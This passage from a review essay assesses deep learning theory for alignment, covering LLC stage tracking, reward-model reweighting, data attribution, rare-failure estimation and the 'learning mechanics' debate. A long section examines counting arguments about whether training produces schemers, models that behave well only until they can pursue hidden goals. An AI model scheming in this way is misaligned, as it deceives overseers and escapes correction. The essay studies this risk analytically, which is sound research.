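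Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) tracked the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) while training a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

| Training steps | What changed |
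|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token so that the model can repeat what followed it |
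| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

Training from other random starting weights gave similar boundaries. But Catherine Olsson and others had already described induction heads in 2022, so Hoogland and colleagues knew what to look for. The LLC also fell in the third stage, whereas the typical transition in the theory is a rise like the one from A to B. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining such falls in theory remains an open problem.

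Their second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. From step 40,000 to step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and the LLC fell. The loss on typical inputs would not have revealed the worsening on large ones. Statistics of the Hessian, the usual way to measure the shape of the loss, did not show the stage boundaries clearly.

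The grade for this case is *explained afterwards only*. The theory provided a useful measurement but did not forecast when the stages would occur or what the models would learn in them. Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as two case studies and say that a causal link between the LLC and the model's structure has not yet been shown.

### A check against a known mechanism

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes the LLC among the field's tools. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the LLC to the number of bits needed to describe a network. Neither paper establishes whether LLC estimates identify the parts of a large model that matter for a given behaviour.

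Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B, a public language model with 144 components, using the task of closing nested brackets. They switched off components, observed the effect, and identified 26 that account for most of the model's performance on the task. They then measured the shape of the loss around every component at 154 points in training.

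The standard sampling method failed at this scale. It moved each weight by several times that weight's size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When the researchers strengthened the pull towards the starting point enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. They therefore built their own procedure, which keeps only samples that preserve the predictions.

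In that region, nearly all of the estimate came from ordinary second-order curvature. At one typical setting, the fourth-order correction was about 0.03% of the total. This weakens the argument for using the LLC instead of older curvature measures, because singular learning theory is distinctive for how it treats directions without curvature.

Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its importance to the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But Ji and colleagues got nearly the same correlation, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the typical trend in importance across the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all components share. A count of the constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growth of the 26 components that perform the task.

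At the end of training, ranking the components by their estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified the mechanism, the correlation was 0.16.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), from another group, proposes a direct estimate of the volume of similar networks around a trained one that requires less compute. It needs only a few samples and also works for networks that are not at a minimum of the loss.

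### Correcting a reward model

The theory's most practical use so far is on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers train these models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. People often prefer the longer answer, and reward models exaggerate this preference.

*Patterning* (2026) introduced a method for changing what a network learns by reweighting its training data, and tested it on small transformers with artificial tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

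The researchers sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model, as in an LLC estimate. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they measured whether the model's loss on that pair rose and fell together with its loss on a set of test questions. If it did, giving the pair more weight in training should lower the loss on those questions. Physicists use the same reasoning to calculate a magnet's susceptibility, which is how strongly it responds to a field, from its random fluctuations when no field is applied. The researchers then solved for the training-pair weights that should produce the change they wanted, and retrained the model.

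The test questions came from the RM-Bench benchmark. In its Easy questions the better answer is longer or more formatted, in the Normal ones the two answers match in style, and in the Hard ones the worse answer is longer or more formatted. The aim was to raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on the others.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
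| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain of 14.2 points on Hard questions is similar to the best published result for SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features while the model runs. Reweighting by answer length alone did far worse. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, and partly on a model from another family.

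The gain on Hard came with an almost equal loss on Easy, so the model became less biased without becoming more accurate overall. Wang and colleagues chose the target and strength of the reweighting by trying several options on RM-Bench itself and consulting RewardBench 2. Accuracy on Hard chat questions rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but accuracy on Hard programming questions stayed at about 29%.

One side effect concerned safety: accuracy on the Easy version of RM-Bench's sensitive-sounding requests that a model should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal, since a method that discourages length would work against them. They changed how the method treated these pairs and confirmed that this small group caused much of the drop. A second target that handled each subject separately raised overall accuracy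 by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

The direction of the change on Easy and Hard questions is graded *predicted in advance* because the researchers calculated the weights before retraining. This grade is less secure than usual because they tuned the method on the same questions. The result is a proof of concept on a benchmark, and a stronger test would be to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model and check whether its answers improve.

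### The dispute over singular learning theory

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, questioned the theory's importance, especially for explaining why networks do well on new data. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, replied that people want the theory to explain learning from limited data and double descent, but that it currently falls short. Foré agreed that Skalse's preferred explanation was closer to how people train networks, but argued that it also counts as learning theory for singular models.

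The main weakness of singular learning theory as an account of training is its assumption that Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent are somehow related. A defender of the theory acknowledged, in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that one argument about test error depends on this assumption. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that recommends the theory to alignment researchers, concedes that most of the theory's results are Bayesian and that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

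Researchers are trying to close the gap between Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and others found that both make sudden transitions in very small networks. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a result in which the long-run behaviour of gradient descent resembles the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region of parameter space. Because exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) instead studies how the shape of the loss affects noisy gradient descent with small steps. The equivalent work for reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the connection between the original theory and the stages seen in ordinary training as a conjecture.

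A second objection would apply even if training were Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that Watanabe's formula becomes exact only with unlimited data, and that its errors on a finite dataset can be enormous for networks with many weights.

A model with one weight u and loss u⁴ + 0.001u² illustrates the problem. For extremely small u the squared term is larger, so the theory gives a learning coefficient of λ = ½. But with n examples, the probable values of u² are around 1/√n, so the squared term matters only once 1/√n falls below 0.001, at about a million examples. With fewer examples, the weight behaves as if λ were ¼. A large network may have very many directions like this in weight space.

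The LLC estimate can still be useful despite both objections, because it describes the loss around the weights that training found, however training found them. But researchers who drop the Bayesian account also lose the free-energy formula, which is their main reason to expect a change in the LLC to mean something. They then have to establish by experiment what such a change means.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

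Data attribution means finding the training examples that caused a particular output. The obvious method is to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see what changes, but with a million examples that would take a million training runs.

A linear model makes retraining unnecessary, because a formula gives the answer. *TRAK* (2023) therefore replaces the trained network with its linear approximation, the same step that leads to the NTK, but taken at the final weights instead of the random initial ones. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. For squared error, removing example j changes the output at x by about

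−g(x)ᵀ (Σₖ g(xₖ)g(xₖ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(xⱼ) · (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The two gradients measure how much x and xⱼ depend on the same weights. The matrix between them reduces the influence of directions that many other examples also determine, and the last factor is the network's remaining error on example j.

With a single weight, all of these are ordinary numbers. Suppose the training examples' squared gradients sum to 100, example j has a gradient of 2 and an error of 0.5, and x has a gradient of 3. Removing j changes the output at x by −3 × 2 × 0.5/100 = −0.03. The formula leaves out a small correction, so its result differs slightly from the exact change of −0.031.

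For a network with 100 million weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries. TRAK randomly compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. If each list has 4,096 numbers, the matrix has only about 17 million entries. For classifiers, the formula is similar but uses their predicted probabilities.

To test such scores, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples, then check whether the totals rank the retrained models' outputs in the right order. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it tests the scores against evidence that was not used to calculate them.

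TRAK's developers applied it to image classifiers, to the language models BERT and mT5, and to CLIP, which links images with text. They warn that its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation holds. A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), found that this approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. It also found that the shortcut for removing one example adds almost no error, but that compressing the gradients too much can make even highly influential examples indistinguishable from unimportant ones. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

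Simon and colleagues name data attribution among the practical gains from theory. The influence of training examples was *predicted in advance*, because the scores are calculated without retraining the model. But as with fine-tuning, the linearization starts from trained weights, so this success does not support the infinite-width kernel.

A developer who finds a harmful answer could use attribution to look for the documents behind it. Wang and colleagues, for example, diagnosed their reward model this way, although their susceptibilities average over many sampled models instead of linearizing one. They found a specific group of training pairs and confirmed its role by experiment, so the benefit doesn't depend on the exact size of any score.

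### Estimating behaviour without running the network

If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations will probably miss it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, want to calculate the probability of such rare failures from the model's weights.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over all inputs. Most infinite-width theory instead fixes the input and averages over random weights, so it describes a typical network rather than the one a developer has built.

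The calculation is simple in the first layer. If the squares of the weights leading into a unit add up to 2, the unit's weighted sum of inputs is Gaussian with standard deviation √2, and its average output after a ReLU is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. Estimating this average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.08. If the first layer is wide, the central limit theorem makes the next layer's sums nearly Gaussian too.

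The preactivations of a finite-width network are not exactly Gaussian, and the errors from treating them as Gaussian build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues therefore track correlations between units and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian. If they track cumulants up to order K, the squared error falls as 1/n^K with the width n. By their theorem, their best version is about n times faster than sampling when a wide network requires high accuracy. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks.

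At a width of 256, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, but other overheads take up most of the running time in the current software.

The error analysis also showed that a straightforward version of the algorithm would fail, and it suggested two fixes. When the researchers removed these fixes, the error stopped shrinking with width, as the analysis predicted.

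The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. In these tests, each output of the final layer was 1 if a unit's value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With the computation needed to run about 5,700 random inputs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,700. The paper's method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,700.

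Because the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can minimize it directly. In principle, this would let a developer train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data. Wu and colleagues tried the method on a much simpler problem, teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

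The claim about wide random networks was *predicted in advance*, although the derivation and the tests appeared together. Nobody has shown that it holds for trained models. Training makes weights depend on one another, which breaks the argument from random sums. Wu and colleagues think a method for trained networks would probably need a record of the training process. They suggest splitting the weights into a part that training organized and a random remainder, but leave the details to later work. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the text people send to a chatbot.

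### Renormalization as a basis for interpretability

Physicists use renormalization to find out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. Each step merges groups of variables into a coarser description, then rescales the result so it can be compared with the original.

Suppose 1,024 units each carry the same weak signal plus independent noise. We merge them in pairs, adding their values and dividing by √2 so that the noise stays the same size. Each round strengthens the signal by a factor of √2 and reduces the skewness of the noise by the same factor. After ten rounds, one number remains, with a signal 32 times stronger and noise 32 times less skewed. Physicists would call the signal relevant and the exact shape of the noise irrelevant, and they can calculate how small an error we make by ignoring that shape.

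*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes interpretability tools with the same kind of guarantee. Its example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. A small autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists, and a larger one may split it into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. An auditor who uses the smaller one needs to know whether the details it leaves out could change the model's behaviour.

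Using renormalization for interpretability is so far a research plan. Interpretability researchers developed sparse autoencoders without it, and Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that little work exists on the kind of tools they want. They don't claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions under which renormalization works in physics.

The main difficulty is deciding which parts of a network to merge. In a magnet, neighbouring atoms interact most strongly, so it makes sense to merge them. A language model has no such obvious geometry. Its scale might be the length of text, the eigenvalues of a kernel or a combination of several measures. If the merged parts don't belong together, the coarse description may hide the interactions an auditor is looking for. We therefore can't judge the proposal until somebody builds such a tool and tests its guarantee on a trained network.

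## Can the theory say what dispositions training will produce?

Some alignment researchers worry that training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well only so that its developers won't change it before it can pursue other goals. A schemer and an honest model could give the same answers throughout training, so the training data would not favour either one. Which one training produced would then depend on its inductive bias, and both sides of the debate about scheming appeal to research on that bias.

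### Random networks favour simple functions

For example, a single unit might have two random weights, u and v, each equally likely to be positive or negative. It outputs 1 if ux₁ + vx₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and each input is 0 or 1. Any two negative weights make the unit always output 0, so that function has a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/16 if all 16 possible functions of the two inputs were equally likely. The unit can't produce 10 of the 16 functions.

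Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran the same kind of count on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

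If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about

1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) = 1/(88.7r)

which is 1.1% for the most common function and 0.01% for the hundredth. The formula has no fitted constants. All the common functions were simple, in the sense that their lists of 128 outputs compress well.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. It limits the probability of a function f to

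P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of f's shortest description and the constants a and b depend on the network's design. The formula only sets a ceiling. A network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it, so the researchers needed the experiment to show that the bias exists.

They could not count functions this way in larger networks, so they calculated the probabilities with the infinite-width Gaussian process. A four-layer convolutional network was again more likely to produce simple labelings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs than complex ones.

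The same probabilities give a guarantee about test error. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly. If training picks at random among the weights that fit the data, then with probability 1 − δ the average test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

If every labeling of 10,000 two-class examples were equally likely, P(U) would be 2^(−10,000) and the formula would guarantee only that the error is at most 50%, the same as guessing. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the Gaussian process gave a guarantee of at most 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%. The guarantees are loose, but they rose along with the actual error when the researchers randomized more of the labels.

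The grade is *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*, because engineers already knew that large networks generalize well. The guarantee assumes that training picks at random among the weights that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption directly only on the seven-input network, using two variants of stochastic gradient descent because the plain version did not fit the data.

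### Does training resemble random sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption on more realistic tasks. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They ran the training from a million random starting points and stopped each run when the network had fitted all the images. They then recorded how each trained network labeled the same 100 test images, and treated each distinct list of labels as one function.

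For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Gaussian process after conditioning it on the same training images, because drawing random weights until enough networks fit the data would take far too long.

There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them makes three errors or fewer. A method that was equally likely to pick any function that fits the training data would therefore do no better than guessing. Both methods instead chose mostly from the same few dozen functions, and the functions they chose nearly always made very few errors. The two methods' probabilities of choosing a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

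The match was much worse when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images:

| Training labels | Average error, trained networks | Average error, Gaussian process | Share of trained networks whose function the Gaussian process also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% |
| 20% random | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

Mingard and colleagues explain this by the size of the bias. With clean labels, some functions are so much more probable than others that the details of training hardly matter. Random labels weaken the bias, so the details matter more.

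With clean labels, they found good agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several optimizers. All these tasks had two classes and at most 100 test examples. A larger test set is impractical because doubling its size roughly squares the number of networks needed. Training choices also had some effect. For example, raising Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

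Mingard and colleagues also compared trained networks with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel missed functions that accounted for about a third of the trained networks, so it did worse than the Gaussian process, which doesn't model gradient descent. They suspected that the kernel's infinitely small learning rate was responsible.

The claim that training resembles Bayesian sampling *predicted in advance* the results on small two-class tasks with clean labels, since the Gaussian process gives the probabilities without training. It *predicted wrongly* when a fifth of the labels were random.

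The simplicity bias also depends on how engineers choose the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Greg Yang and Hadi Salman that the bias fades with depth in tanh networks initialized in the chaotic phase.

### The counting argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers partly by how far ahead their goals reach. If developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it might learn to want coins in those ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both versions would get the same reward, so training would not directly penalize the second.

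According to the counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning a high reward now helps it pursue that goal later. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-reward models, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which we should take scheming seriously because training could produce a schemer in many ways. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the argument's general form.

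Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, even though almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the 100 million possible problems wrong.

Networks can represent the bad functions, though a defender might argue otherwise. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were close to those that ordinary training finds.

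Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability unless we have a reason not to. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, we would expect it to land on a corner quite often. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

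Mingard and colleagues' results support the first half of this reply by showing directly that training does not pick evenly among functions, but they do not show that training avoids schemers.

### Counting descriptions instead

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument, which counts the programs or weight settings that produce each function instead of the functions themselves. Simple functions have more such programs or settings, so this count predicts that networks generalize.

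Suppose a model is a string of 1,000 random bits and an honest goal takes 20 bits to write down. The other 980 bits can be anything, so about one string in a million has the honest goal. Suppose there are also a million scheming goals, each of which takes 30 bits. A random string is then about a thousand times more likely to have one of the scheming goals than the honest goal, even though each scheming goal is about a thousand times rarer than the honest one.

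Carlsmith points out that a schemer may also need extra machinery, for instance to work out when to stop behaving well. If that machinery takes 15 more bits, each scheming goal becomes about 33,000 times rarer, and honest models outnumber schemers by 32 to 1.

So the corrected argument can support either side, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for a large model. Once we weight goals by simplicity, the large number of possible goals no longer settles the question by itself. The number of scheming goals still seems to matter, because the total weight depends on it, so one commenter's objection that counting then adds nothing seems too strong.

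Belrose answered critics of the essay by returning to the principle of indifference, arguing that if the principle is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever we think goals are. This works against a count that treats all goals as equally likely, but not against one that uses the actual distribution of random weights, since that distribution is a fact about how engineers start training.

### How much simpler is a schemer?

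Carlsmith tries to estimate how much schemers benefit from having simpler goals. He assumes that any capable model already represents concepts such as honesty and reward, so a goal only has to point to one of them. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest scheming goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. He concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

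That conclusion follows if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, but not if it matters because training resembles random sampling. Carlsmith mentions the second possibility, citing Mingard, but says he had not looked into it in any depth. Under random sampling, a goal's probability depends on the number of bits saved, not on their share of the model. If probabilities are close to the ceiling 2^(−aK + b), saving 50 bits makes a goal about 10¹⁵ times more probable when a = 1, and 32 times more probable when a = 0.1. We can't infer the value of a for goals in a language model from the experiments on Boolean functions and photographs.

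Carlsmith notes that a very strong simplicity bias could also give a model trained to collect gold coins the goal "maximize hydrogen", if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this would happen, partly because he suspects that the path training takes matters.

Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. This is weak evidence about language models, which already have to change an answer completely when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

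*You Are What You Eat* argues the opposite. Following human values may require many detailed rules and exceptions, so a shortcut that satisfies the training data may need fewer effective parameters. A model that learned the shortcut would be misaligned, but not necessarily a schemer.

### Where infinite-width theory comes in

None of the arguments about scheming relies on the infinite-width limit as a premise. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the bias in their small network by direct sampling. Researchers use the limit to calculate probabilities for larger networks, and so it supports the claim that training behaves like random sampling. Belrose and Pope also use it in a supporting argument that wider networks never generalize worse. In a footnote, they restrict this claim to networks trained with μP, and Vyas and colleagues found that some networks with lazy scaling do generalize worse when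 they are wider.

The results for small classifiers do not carry over to the goals of a large model. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its labels on test images of the same kind as the training images. A scheming model behaves well on inputs like its training data, so this method would count it as the same function as an honest model.

Developers usually give a chatbot its final character by fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights, whereas the Gaussian process describes networks with random initial weights. The Gaussian process also has fixed features, so it can't represent a network that learns a concept such as reward and then starts to pursue it. And people's ratings of chatbot answers are noisy, which is closer to the case with random labels, where the match broke down.

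Hubinger (2022) says in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that researchers do not understand inductive biases well. He separately analyses low path dependence, where training reaches much the same kind of model whatever route it takes, and high path dependence, where the order in which the model learns things matters. The Bayesian-sampling results are evidence for low path dependence in small classifiers. If large models are highly path dependent, even an exact count over weights would not give the right probabilities.

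### Measuring the bias directly

Recent studies measure simplicity bias more directly, though not for goals. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures relied on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequency, meaning how quickly a network's output varies with its input. It finds that the bias's effect depends on the type of image task.

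*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. The total length of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its errors on the data. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The better rule takes fewer bits in total once there are more than 2,250 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from shortcuts to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor.

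If a schemer and an honest model make the same errors in training, they have the same loss per example. More data of the same kind would then never favour the honest model, and only a difference in description length could favour one over the other.

To settle the dispute, a theory would have to calculate the probability that a model misbehaves on inputs where it has reason to think nobody is checking. The calculation would have to start from the pretrained weights, include the effect of the optimizer, and add up the probabilities of all scheming goals. It would also have to be accurate enough to tell 25% from 0.1%. Agreement to within a factor of ten on each function, as in the digit experiment, might not be enough.

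Theorists could start with a simpler case. In a 2023 study by Lauro Langosco and others, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. It learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A theory of inductive bias could predict that percentage before training, and how it changes with the size of the network or the number of other goals that fit the original game.

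## Is further investment in the theory justified for alignment?

Alignment researchers rely on some parts of the theory and ignore others. We can find out which by looking for each part in alignment papers and essays, such as those on reward models, rare failures and scheming, and in funders' published research agendas. *Learning Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists questions the institute wants answered about training dynamics, generalization, human oversight and robustness. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) summarizes 21 areas of AI safety research that the charitable funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to support.

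In the table, "used" means alignment researchers have built a method or experiment on the strand. "Cited" means they mention it in an argument or raise it as an open question.

| Strand | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signal propagation | Neither | Wu and colleagues' estimates of rare failures use a similar central-limit argument, but not the results about depth and initial weights |
| Kernel limit | Cited | The debate over scheming draws on the related Gaussian-process results; data attribution uses the same linear approximation, but at trained weights |
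| μP | Cited | Belrose and Pope mention it in a footnote about wide networks |
| Large-learning-rate dynamics | Cited | UK AISI asks for a critical learning rate in training AI systems to debate honestly |
| Double descent | Cited | Foré named it as something people want singular learning theory to explain |
| Scaling-law theory | Cited | UK AISI asks what determines the exponents, and whether scaling laws could forecast hidden goals |
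| Singular learning theory | Used | Hoogland and colleagues tracked stages of training with it, and Wang and colleagues corrected a reward model |

The check is rough, because researchers may use a strand without publishing the work as alignment research, but it suggests that the field uses most of the theory only as background. The parts of UK AISI's agenda on training dynamics, generalization and oversight don't mention the kernel limit, μP or double descent, and Open Philanthropy's summaries mention none of the seven strands.

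### The case for "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues want theorists to build on this work under the name learning mechanics, which they chose because gradients move a network's weights much as forces move an object through space. They want to predict averages and other summary quantities, rather than describe every weight, from the architecture, the data and the training method, and to state where those predictions stop working.

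Simon and colleagues also argue that theory could help governments regulate powerful AI, which they expect will be necessary in some form. They point out that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the important variables for inspectors to measure. They don't name these variables, and a regulator would need ones that track dangerous behaviour rather than training loss. The learning coefficient is a candidate, but in Ji and colleagues' billion-parameter model it matched the importance of components only weakly when the researchers didn't already know the mechanism.

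They also want a firmer basis for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour. Its tools rest on assumptions that researchers rarely prove. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity and that each feature is active on only a few inputs. In 2024 Joshua Engels and others found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture. An auditor whose tool looked only for single directions could miss such structures. A theory of training might predict when they form, and so when the auditor can trust the tool.

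Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say learning mechanics is farther from psychology than interpretability is. Alignment is largely about goals, so most of the theory's safety benefit would have to come through interpretability, and the theory could succeed as a physics of learning without helping anyone judge a model's goals.

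Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who say that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They argue that successful deep networks are fairly recent, experiments on them are quick, and researchers have joined from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Other sceptics say that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one small part can be useful without a theory of the whole, and cite empirical scaling laws, learning-rate scaling, data attribution and some optimizers. Of these, only data attribution helps anyone check what a model has learned. The others mainly help developers train better models for the same money.

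### What critics object to

Critics in the alignment field say that theorists mostly explain what experimenters have already found. They accept μP as an exception, but add that a toy model gives much the same rules. They also say that engineers who train language models have told them academic theory is no help. This report is second-hand, and it can't be true of every team, since several developers have published models trained with μP. Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, claims in its announcement of Simon and colleagues' paper that developers use μP in production-scale training, but it doesn't name them.

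The critics think much simpler mathematics has done more for safety. Their example is superposition, which Liu and Gore use to explain why wider models have lower loss. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic studied superposition by training tiny networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list.

A network can represent five features in two dimensions by giving them directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU removes all four false readings. The true feature still reads 0.69, and the network can restore it to 1 by using longer vectors. This method depends on features rarely being active together, because their readings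 interfere when they are.

This takes little more than trigonometry. Sparse autoencoders followed from this line of work, and the critics say at least one leading AI developer uses variants of them in production.

The comparison is a good argument against elaborate theory but a weaker one against theory in general, because the pentagon is itself a solvable simplified model. Such models are the first kind of evidence Simon and colleagues give for learning mechanics. The pentagon was useful because interpretability researchers were already asking how networks store so many features.

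The critics also object that even if learning mechanics meets all its goals, it would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. The nearest exception is Wu and colleagues' method, which calculates the behaviour of a particular network, but so far only when its weights are random.

### Is a theory of data missing?

Some researchers draw a different conclusion from the theory's limited success. They argue that its mathematics is already sophisticated, so if it still explains little about large language models, the important complexity probably lies in the data.

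The argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning method does well on completely arbitrary data. If a fine-tuned model handles new cases well, its task must therefore share structure with the text it trained on earlier. Writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but we wouldn't know how to calculate that from the three tasks' loss functions alone.

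The critics of learning mechanics aren't persuaded by this either. The theorem applies to the learner as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing however much text we show it. They also ask why a sophisticated theory of data should be more useful than a sophisticated theory of training. Simon and colleagues think that both are necessary and include a theory of data in their programme.

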